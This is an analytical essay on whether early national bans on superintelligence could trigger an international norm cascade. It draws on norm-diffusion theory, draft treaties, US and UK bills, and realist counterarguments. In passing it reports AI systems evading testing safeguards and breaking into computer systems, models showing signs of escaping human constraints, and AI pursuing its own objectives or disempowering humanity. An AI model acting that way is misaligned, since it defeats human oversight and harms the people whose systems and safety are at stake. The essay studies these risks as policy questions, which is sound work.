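# Norm Cascades and Early Movers in Banning Superintelligence

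## The norm life-cycle model and what a superintelligence ban would ask of states

A norm cascade is the rapid spread of a new standard of behaviour among states once enough of them have adopted it. Political scientists use the term for the middle phase of a longer sequence. Campaigners first win over a handful of governments, most others follow within years or decades, and eventually the standard is taken for granted. Women's suffrage and the ban on anti-personnel landmines both spread roughly this way. Researchers, campaigners and some legislators now want states to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Some of them hope that the first states to restrain themselves would set off a cascade. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how cascades work and on how much the states that matter most to a ban would have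 to give up.

The American political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink gave the sequence its standard form in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for actors of a given kind, here states. Because a norm concerns what states ought to do, a state that breaks one meets disapproval and usually tries to explain itself. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such explanations as evidence that a norm exists, as when the United States showed that it recognised the emerging norm against landmines by arguing that it still needed them in South Korea. They distinguish a norm's existence from compliance with it, so a norm could exist even if the states of most concern ignore it.

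Much of the model's vocabulary came from a law professor, Sunstein, whose *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996) introduced "norm entrepreneurs" for people who set out to change social norms and "norm cascades" for rapid shifts towards new ones. In his explanation, many people obey a norm they privately dislike because open defiance is risky. Each person who defies it makes defiance less risky for the next, until people who keep to the old norm are the ones who attract disapproval. His examples include the attack on apartheid and the fall of Communism. Finnemore and Sikkink applied the idea to states rather than individuals, and put more weight on the pressure that adopters apply to everyone else.

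### The three stages

The life cycle begins with emergence, which is driven mainly by norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations that try to persuade others to adopt a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Through it he pressed governments to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals, and they agreed to this in the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very difficult to explain such people without empathy, altruism or belief in an idea. But they add that entrepreneurs often succeed by redefining others' interests rather than asking them to sacrifice those interests. Military commanders regarded captured doctors as spoils of war, and the Red Cross had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

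Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and the kind of organisation limits what they can do. The World Bank has leverage over poor states, but a network of campaign groups facing a great power has very little and must rely on persuasion. Campaigners must also argue against norms that people already hold, so they sometimes misbehave on purpose. Suffragettes, for example, chained themselves to fences, went on hunger strike and broke the windows of government buildings. Finnemore and Sikkink think that in most cases a norm has to enter treaties or the rules of international organisations before it can spread widely. Written rules specify what counts as a violation and how states will coordinate their response.

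When entrepreneurs have persuaded enough states, the norm reaches its tipping point and the cascade begins. The early movers, which Finnemore and Sikkink call norm leaders, now work with international organisations and campaign networks to press the remaining states to adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call this process socialisation, having considered "contagion" and found it too passive. Adopters praise states that conform, censure those that do not, and back this with material incentives and sanctions. After the tipping point, governments begin to adopt the norm even without the strong domestic movement that was usually needed before.

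Finnemore and Sikkink suggest three reasons why a government that opposed the norm might give in: legitimation, conformity and esteem. Legitimation is the wish to count as a rightful government. A state that others label a rogue loses trust and credibility abroad, and its rulers may lose standing at home too, because citizens judge a government partly by what other countries say about it. Conformity means that states copy their peers to show that they belong. Esteem concerns leaders as people, who want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. The evidence for conformity and esteem comes largely from research on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that it is difficult to generalise to states. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, later drew the practical lesson that norm entrepreneurs can appeal to the desire for a good reputation.

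These are all social rewards, and they should work best on states that feel unsure of their standing. But the desire for status can also work against restraint. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that developing states may adopt high-tech weaponry for status, with little thought about how they would fight with it. For the same reason, a government that sees advanced AI as the mark of a leading power would be less inclined to support a ban.

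Internalisation, the last stage, is reached when people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Few governments now discuss whether slavery is useful or whether armies should spare medics. The main actors are professions and bureaucracies, which train their members to value some things above others, and people follow the norm mostly out of habit rather than choice. This makes the norm powerful but also hard to observe, because officials who never consider an option leave no record of rejecting it.

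### When a norm tips

Finnemore and Sikkink offer two hypotheses about what it takes to reach the tipping point. The first is that norms rarely tip before a third of the states in the system have adopted them. Today that would be 65 of the United Nations' 193 members. In 1930 it would have been about 20 of the roughly 60 states in the system.

The other hypothesis is about which states adopt a norm. Some of them must be critical states, meaning states without which the norm's aim cannot be achieved. France and Britain were essential to the near-universal acceptance of the first Geneva Convention in Europe, since a rule for the treatment of the wounded would have meant little if the large armies had not joined. A state can also be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Finnemore and Sikkink do not think a norm needs every critical state, and a cascade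 can go ahead even if a powerful one refuses.

"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" covers women's suffrage more fully than any other case, and dates the start of emergence to the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, an early women's rights convention in the United States. Campaigners did not launch an international movement until 1904, and it took until 1930, more than eighty years after Seneca Falls, for twenty states to give women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The pace rose from roughly one country every two years between 1890 and 1930 to more than two a year.

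The order of adoption matters as much as the speed. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to enfranchise women. The United States and Britain, where some of the best-known norm entrepreneurs lived, followed ten to twenty years later, so small states copying a dominant one cannot explain the early spread. The reasons for adopting also changed, since every country that enfranchised women before 1930 did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, while some later adopters faced no domestic pressure. These findings rest on *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997), which analysed 133 countries from 1890 to 1990 and found that national political factors lost influence over the century while international links gained it.

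Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, counts more than thirty countries with equal suffrage by 1930, while Finnemore and Sikkink count twenty. Part of the gap may come from how each defines a country, since Teele includes several that the Soviet Union absorbed. But if the higher figure is right, about half the states in the system had adopted the norm by its supposed tipping point, and the match with the one-third threshold seems partly due to how countries were counted.

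Teele also finds that in 28 percent of countries a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage, so those countries were hardly imitating others. In another 44 percent, women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it, and Teele attributes much of this to politicians who expected women to vote for their party. Teele still accepts that an international democratic consensus exerted real normative pull after the Second World War. The acceleration and the growing weight of international influence therefore look solid, but the one-third figure is much shakier, and coercion and party advantage drove the cascade as well as the wish to belong.

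Finnemore and Sikkink call both hypotheses tentative. They say scholars had shown that norms tip but had not explained why, and had no criteria for predicting where, when or how it would happen. They also note that many emergent norms never reach a tipping point. For example, some people who campaigned for suffrage and against slavery also ran a powerful international campaign for temperance, but it failed to reach a critical mass.

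The threshold is also weak evidence because the model was built by induction from existing case studies, and scholars are more likely to write up a norm that spread than one that failed. A threshold drawn from successes cannot show how many norms reached a third of states and stalled. Hollis and Finnemore (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, also warned campaigners against treating the wording of a norm as their main task. Norms often form and spread in ways that their promoters neither intended nor foresaw, and their meaning keeps changing as states apply them. For supporters of a superintelligence ban, then, 65 states is a rule of thumb, and reaching it would not guarantee that the norm spreads further.

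### What a ban would ask of states

Hollis and Finnemore break a norm into four ingredients: the group it applies to, the behaviour it requires, the grounds on which that behaviour counts as proper, and a collective expectation that the group will keep to it. For superintelligence, most of the difficulty lies in the behaviour. Supporters want states to forgo developing the capability, rather than only promise not to use it, because they do not expect anyone to control it. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, describes such systems in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* as agents that would pursue their own objectives, unlike nuclear weapons, which do nothing until a person decides to fire them. If this is right, the danger begins when somebody builds the system.

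Under a ban on use alone, a government could still build superintelligence, keep it in reserve and reconsider using it in a crisis. A ban on development would rule this out. States have accepted such bans before, in the conventions that outlaw developing and stockpiling biological and chemical weapons. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk presenting a treaty proposal, cites both conventions as precedents but warns against concluding that such a treaty would be a normal thing to attempt.

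The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft agreement sets its limits far below that level because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. A state that signed it therefore could not carry on much as before.

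The draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps developers count to measure a run's size. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Owners of more than sixteen top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into monitored facilities. States would also restrict research into better training methods and, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), into more efficient AI chips. They could keep using the AI they already had, but would give up the next generation and training at a scale that several companies had already passed when Scher and colleagues wrote.

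In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar announced in September 2026, counts as superintelligence any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and those able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people across a broad range is a much lower threshold than surpassing them at everything, so a ban that used it would restrict development sooner and require states to give up more. The definition also affects what other states can check. Hollis and Finnemore distinguish rules, which fix in advance what an actor must do, from standards, which somebody has to apply to the facts afterwards. "Do not build superintelligence" is a standard, while a ceiling on training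 is a rule that inspectors can enforce, though it also restricts a good deal of AI that nobody would call superintelligent.

### The critical states

The United States and China are the most critical states, because they lead the field by a wide margin. Next are the places that control the supply of AI chips. The American firm NVIDIA designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. MIRI also identifies high-bandwidth memory as a bottleneck, which would add South Korea, where the largest producers are based. A supplier such as the Netherlands is critical because it can withhold what other states need to build superintelligence, even if it isn't racing to build it itself. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, so it would not count towards the 65.

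Sixty-five states could therefore adopt the norm without slowing the technology at all, if none of these were among them. With suffrage, each adoption achieved part of the goal, since women in New Zealand could vote whatever France decided. A superintelligence ban gives an early mover no such partial success, because a system built in one country could endanger all the others. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country to be effective. They estimated in 2025 that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A deal between the two powers without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Finnemore and Sikkink allow that a norm can cascade without every critical state. This norm may still spread that way, but it could not achieve its purpose without all of them.

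The time scales also don't match. Suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms were spreading faster by the late twentieth century. They pointed to the norm against violence against women, which went from emergence to cascade in under twenty years, still much longer than a lead of six months.

Perhaps for these reasons, MIRI's plan reverses the order of the suffrage case. The United States and China would reach an agreement first, and MIRI expects their influence to bring in nearly everyone else. Sanders and Casar would have one great power, the United States, move first. Their bill would ban superintelligence at home and direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

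The obstacle is what these two governments believe they would be giving up. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes them as competing for a strategic advantage that the loser could not match, so each sees a prize in getting there first and a mortal danger in the other doing so. Opponents of a moratorium regularly argue on these grounds, partly because a lead might compound. Scher and colleagues write that if AI systems take over AI research, those systems could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and a rival slightly behind at the start might never catch up. Some of the resulting capabilities could also undermine nuclear deterrence.

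Campaigners reply by trying to redefine the interest, much as the Red Cross did with military commanders. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building such a system, since it could overpower any government's security forces. If leaders came to believe this, they would expect to lose much less military or economic power by adopting a ban, though they would still expect to lose some. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement forgoes beneficial AI, gives up the American lead, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and risks exposing sensitive information to inspectors. A leader who thinks superintelligence is controllable, or merely suspects that the other side thinks so, has no reason to accept Miotti's premise.

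In the cases behind the life-cycle model, states seldom had to give up an advantage over their rivals to adopt a norm. Giving women the vote, for example, did not weaken a state against its rivals. Finnemore and Sikkink did test their ideas on the laws of war, which they chose because security is where one would least expect norms to matter, and the Geneva Convention gives those ideas some support. But an army that spares enemy medics gives up very little military power, and it gains some protection for its own medics. Under a superintelligence ban, the United States and China would give up something that each suspects could decide the contest between them. It is unclear whether praise, censure and the wish to belong can persuade states to give up that much, or whether a model built largely from less demanding norms no longer applies.

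## The case that early movers can start a cascade, and how far the campaign has got

Campaigners for a ban believe the first state to adopt one could change what other governments think they would be giving up by following it. The main campaigners work at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank focused on large-scale risks from technology, and at Miotti's group ControlAI, or sit in the US Congress and the British Parliament. They talk mostly about national security and hardly mention norms. No single text sets out the whole argument, but its parts fit the life-cycle model well and together describe four steps from one country's ban to a cascade.

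### From one country's ban to a cascade

A domestic ban would officially recognize the danger of superintelligence. Miotti complains that most policymakers have heard only about the profits AI executives promise. He thinks they neither recognize superintelligence as a threat to national security nor have the will to act on it. A legislature can hardly vote on a ban without taking a view on whether that threat is real. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who brought a ban before the British Parliament, makes a modest version of this argument in his PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He admits that his bill may not produce an international agreement by itself, but expects it to "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

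A cascade among governments would resemble the kind Sunstein describes among individuals, in which people hide their dislike of a norm until others speak up. Officials who worry about superintelligence may also keep quiet, for fear of sounding alarmist. The Future of Life Institute organised its October 2025 petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build superintelligence. A national law could create similar common knowledge among governments.

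A domestic ban would also weaken the charge of hypocrisy. Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home while adopting a policy of preventing its development everywhere else. If Washington did only the second, other governments could reply that it was protecting its companies' lead. But a ban only answers this charge if the state gives something up. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says the country lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Washington and Beijing could therefore discount a British ban, since Britain would give up little. An American ban would be far more convincing because the United States would give up more, but that also makes it hard to pass.

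The third step is imitation, because once one country has a working law, campaigners elsewhere can copy its definitions and enforcement powers instead of arguing from a slogan. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's proposal, combines a prohibition with powers of monitoring and control. In a House of Lords debate that Westminster Brief transcribes, a peer took up a precedent that Baroness Harding had raised. In the 1980s, the Warnock committee, a British inquiry into fertility treatment, proposed that scientists should not keep human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. According to Harding, this helped set a global standard long before the science had reached that point.

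The Warnock rule is a good precedent for a medium-sized country setting a limit early and others adopting it, which is one of the things the campaign needs. But few governments saw embryo research as a contest they could lose, so the rule is a poor guide to how states behave when the stakes are high.

Finally, enough bans would change what people expect of a responsible state. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), by FLI's president, lists measures that "every country must immediately implement", including licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Aguirre presents these as what governments already do with every other industry, so a government without such rules would be an exception. He would also bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from national markets. Miotti would have members of an agreement prevent development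 on their own soil and respond to attempts elsewhere with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. This is very close to what Finnemore and Sikkink call socialisation.

Miotti concedes that Washington has little appetite for international cooperation. He replies that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. That is true, but a superintelligence ban is supposed to stop anyone from building the technology, and several more states have built nuclear weapons since 1945.

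Supporters also think the first move has to come soon. Miotti expects better algorithms and more efficient chips to reduce the resources needed to build superintelligence, possibly so far within a few years that nobody could monitor compliance with a ban. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now rather than wait for "another warning shot".

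### From the Statement to the bills

FLI released its Statement on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. The text does not specify who would judge the consensus, which state should go first or how anyone would check compliance. Leaving these questions open probably made it easier for people who disagree about them to sign.

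The signatories are varied. The AI Safety Newsletter lists five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right. It calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Miotti names former US national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By the Future of Life Institute's own count, at least 71,390 people have signed, including 5,000 through the campaign group Ekō.

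The demands have become stronger over time. In March 2023 FLI asked developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Its letter is the first in a series that the blogger thezvi compares with the new statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Later in 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that only acknowledged the risk of extinction.

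FLI published a poll of American adults alongside the Statement. According to its summary, quoted by a commenter on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), 64 percent felt that superhuman AI "should not be developed until it is proven" safe, and only 5 percent supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". Thezvi reports the first figure as 64 percent agreement with the Statement, but the poll's wording is easier to accept than a ban. Few people would want anyone to build a dangerous machine before proving it safe, and the wording leaves out how long the proof might take and whether China would wait too. "Fast" and "unregulated" also make the status quo sound worse than a neutral description would. The poll is good evidence that Americans are wary, but much weaker evidence that they would accept the disadvantages of stopping before other countries do.

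Public opinion matters at this stage because the countries that enfranchised women before 1930 all did so under strong domestic pressure. Senator Sanders seems to be thinking similarly. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu (*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026).

The campaign also has organisations behind it, which Finnemore and Sikkink consider essential. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include FLI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Not all of the movement asks for a ban, though. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition promoted by online creators with over 300 million subscribers, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety planned to deliver the petition to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn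 2026.

In the United States, Sanders and Congressman Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, under a definition that also covers some less capable systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also impose an immediate pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

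Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the two lawmakers call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The foreign policy clause matters most for a cascade, because it would make the United States a norm leader in the model's full sense. It would commit the country to pursuing international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world.

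The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI and one of those supporters, thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Critics say the bill covers too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Casar has named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress.

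The British campaign began in the House of Lords. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). Five days later Lord Leong, answering a related question for the government, acknowledged that some experts expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. He also mentioned the AI Security Institute, which helps the government assess serious risks (Hansard, 2026).

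Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for their own legislation. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two houses, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories came from at least four parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

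The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills of this kind very rarely become law and that ControlAI drafted this one. ControlAI also published the letter and supported Lord Hunt, so it is difficult to tell how much of this activity would continue without the group. Dunant's Red Cross began with a few committed people too, so this is normal for the first stage, but it means that the letter, the bill and the debate are not three independent signs of support.

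### Zero states out of 65

As of December 2026, no state has enacted a ban on superintelligence or publicly pledged to do so. Under the one-third hypothesis, the threshold would be 65 states. Breese found in October that no country had a law specific to superintelligence, though there were proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

Britain's government has claimed otherwise. Narayan announced in the autumn that the country had in effect banned superintelligence already. He pointed to the missing infrastructure, argued that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that the copyright claim overstates English law, as Breese reports. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those who use other people's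 work without permission mainly risk a civil lawsuit. Even if Narayan were right about the law, Britain would not have adopted the norm. For Hollis and Finnemore, a norm includes the reasons a behaviour counts as proper, and copyright law protects creative work for reasons unrelated to the dangers of superintelligence.

Governments have been much more willing to endorse weaker measures. On 21 September 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators access. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". The published list names 20 countries and the European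 Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later, and *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026) reported 26 by 25 September. The United States and China had not signed.

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). They agreed on common evaluations, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The developers also promised mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training. Four of the nine governments (Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone) were not on the original list for the Finnish and Norwegian call. Even if none of the four joined it later, by these counts at most 30 states have endorsed either document.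 That is less than half of 65, for a norm under which states would give up far less than under a ban.

The two documents also bear on the first step of the campaigners' argument. The signatories of the call warn of serious risks to safety and security, and the Paris signatories name loss of control among the dangers. *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (PoliticsHome, 2026) reports that Burnham has also warned that AI could develop faster than people can control it. Many governments have therefore officially recognised the danger, but they have concluded that they need testing and reporting, and no state has passed a ban. Burnham has promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and to develop a new global code, but the code is meant to capture the benefits of AI as well as deal with the risks. This weakens the idea that official recognition is the main thing missing.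 Supporters can fairly reply that recognition has only just begun, and that in September the signatories were responding to the summer's incidents, in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems.

### Washington and Beijing

American policy opposes any international ban. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). In the same speech he said that the official name for artificial intelligence would now be "super intelligence". If people adopt the name, American campaigners will have to explain that they want to ban something much narrower than what their president means by it.

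Trump's less formal remarks have varied more. On 14 September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while granting that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management, Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Over two months he went from denying the danger to accepting some of it, but American policy on international control did not change.

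China's official position is more favourable to international governance but contains no offer to stop. At a conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping spoke of AI that will "always remain under human control". After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the dangers, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes both.

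Commentary in China has gone further than policy. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay does not bind the government, but it suggests that officials in Beijing can now voice such fears openly. If many of them came to believe that nobody could control superintelligence, China would have less to lose from a ban. But they might also conclude that China should build it first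 and more carefully.

Among the states that supply the chip industry, the Netherlands has signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration. South Korea was not on the original list for the September call and did not sign the Paris Declaration.

### How to tell an emerging norm from a failing one

A sceptic would say that neither signatures nor bills count as adoption, because signing a statement is easy and a bill that the government opposes is mostly a way of getting attention. The campaigners' best answer is that norms always start this way. New Zealand became the first country to give women the vote in 1893, so for 45 years after Seneca Falls no country had adopted that norm either. The superintelligence campaign went from the Statement to bills in two national legislatures in less than a year.

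This answer is correct, but it applies equally well to norms that failed. The temperance movement also had petitions, committed organisers and sympathetic legislators. It even got several countries, including the United States and Finland, to outlaw alcohol, though they later repealed the bans. Such activity is therefore weak evidence that a norm will succeed, and one or two national bans would not be conclusive.

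How governments refuse is more informative. Finnemore and Sikkink counted American excuses over landmines as a sign that the norm existed. Narayan's claim that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence is a little like that. However doubtful the legal reasoning, a minister who says this evidently thinks a ban is something to take credit for. Trump gave no such sign in his speech to the General Assembly, where he ridiculed the danger itself. His later remark about guardrails and China comes closer to pleading special circumstances, but it concerns restraint in general rather than a ban.

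Much also depends on whether the weaker norm of testing and reporting leads to a ban or replaces one. It could lead to a ban because a state that measures capabilities will at some point have to decide which of them are unacceptable. It could replace one by letting governments say that they have acted. The autumn's two documents contain evidence for both outcomes. The Paris Declaration brought in leading developers and a promise of shutdown mechanisms, but its signatories left out the proposed institution that would convene states at capability thresholds. If the G20 code of 2027 sets a level of capability at which development must stop, a norm in favor of a ban is probably emerging. If the code is another set of evaluation standards, that would suggest that testing is replacing a ban.

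The campaign's turn towards recursive self-improvement, which both Casar and Aguirre now single out, is harder to interpret. Campaigners may be settling for what they can get, or they may have found a clearer rule than "do not build superintelligence". How the next bill treats ordinary AI assistance in research should help show which, because a ban that exempted most of it would restrict very little.

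The strongest sign of a cascade would be a ban in a state that has something to lose by it, or in one where no campaign had asked for it. A ban in the first kind of state would show that strategic disadvantage can be overcome, while Finnemore and Sikkink expect the second kind to act only after a tipping point. A ban in a country without frontier developers or chip suppliers would raise the number of bans without testing either possibility. Supporters think they have little time. Miotti thinks that monitoring could become impossible within a few years, but at the pace of women's suffrage, a norm that began with the 2025 Statement would not reach its tipping point until shortly after 2100.

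## The case that high strategic stakes stop a cascade

Sceptics see the strategic stakes as a bigger problem than the slow pace of past cascades. They argue that states accept restraints that require little sacrifice, so women's suffrage and the landmine ban are no guide to how states would treat a technology that could decide which of them dominates. In their view, more early movers would not help, because the United States and China would still put their own security ahead of other governments' disapproval.

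### The price of stopping alone

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, raised this objection soon after FLI's 2023 letter. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) warned that advocates of a "unilateral halt" had overlooked how it might erode existing advantages over authoritarian competitors such as China. FLI had asked every laboratory to pause, but AEI evidently doubted that all of them would. It cited the Soviet Union, which raced ahead with biological weapons despite a treaty against them. James Pethokoukis, also of AEI, wrote in 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on why states might want a pause, quotes this line as typical of policy debate. Pethokoukis pressed the point again in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), which asks readers to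 imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful AI in late 2022.

Brands argues in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (2025) that the country that leads in an era's key technologies tends to set that era's rules. If so, a country that falls behind also loses some of its ability to spread norms. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms spread more easily from states that others regard as successful models. Other states would therefore be less likely to follow a state that lost ground by giving up advanced AI.

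Castro (2025), in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, instead argues that the danger is speculative and that a ban would weaken the economy and national security without making anyone safer. American leaders' objections are mostly about competition with China. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to Beijing, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

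Supporters of a ban concede much of this. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes an American ban on new data centres, calling it "unilateral disarmament". ControlAI still wants Washington to prohibit superintelligence, since it thinks no country would lose by forgoing it. But this works only if a ban can leave other AI alone, and the low training limits in MIRI's draft agreement would restrict other AI too. The heads of two leading AI companies have also made their support for slowing down conditional on others doing the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would back a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said much the same about other countries, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

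Much of the objection is therefore to stopping alone, and it is much weaker if the rival stops too. Even AEI has published a version of this view. Brands writes in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that a country considering a pause needs to get serious about securing reciprocal Chinese restraint.

### Why some realists reject a joint halt too

Realists explain state behavior mainly by power and fear. They accept that states imitate one another, but they expect the imitation to spread weapons. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), argued that competing states copy the military innovations of the most capable among them because falling behind is dangerous. On this view, more states would try to match an American lead in AI than would copy an American ban.

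The strategist Colin Gray went further in *House of Cards* (1992), arguing that states need arms control only when they are hostile enough to fight, and that the same hostility prevents them from accepting limits that matter. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply his thinking to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect any treaty to bind the United States more than China, because American law would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They also think China wants controls because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else. They advise the United States to deny China the technology and develop it as fast as possible.

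As evidence, Dodge and Hochberg cite the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms control treaties and Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. The German case supports their argument less than it seems to, because the other powers knew about the breaches but lacked the political will to respond. It shows that detection is useless without enforcement, not that rivals can never restrain each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did limit their strategic weapons, although a realist could answer that both had far more than they needed.

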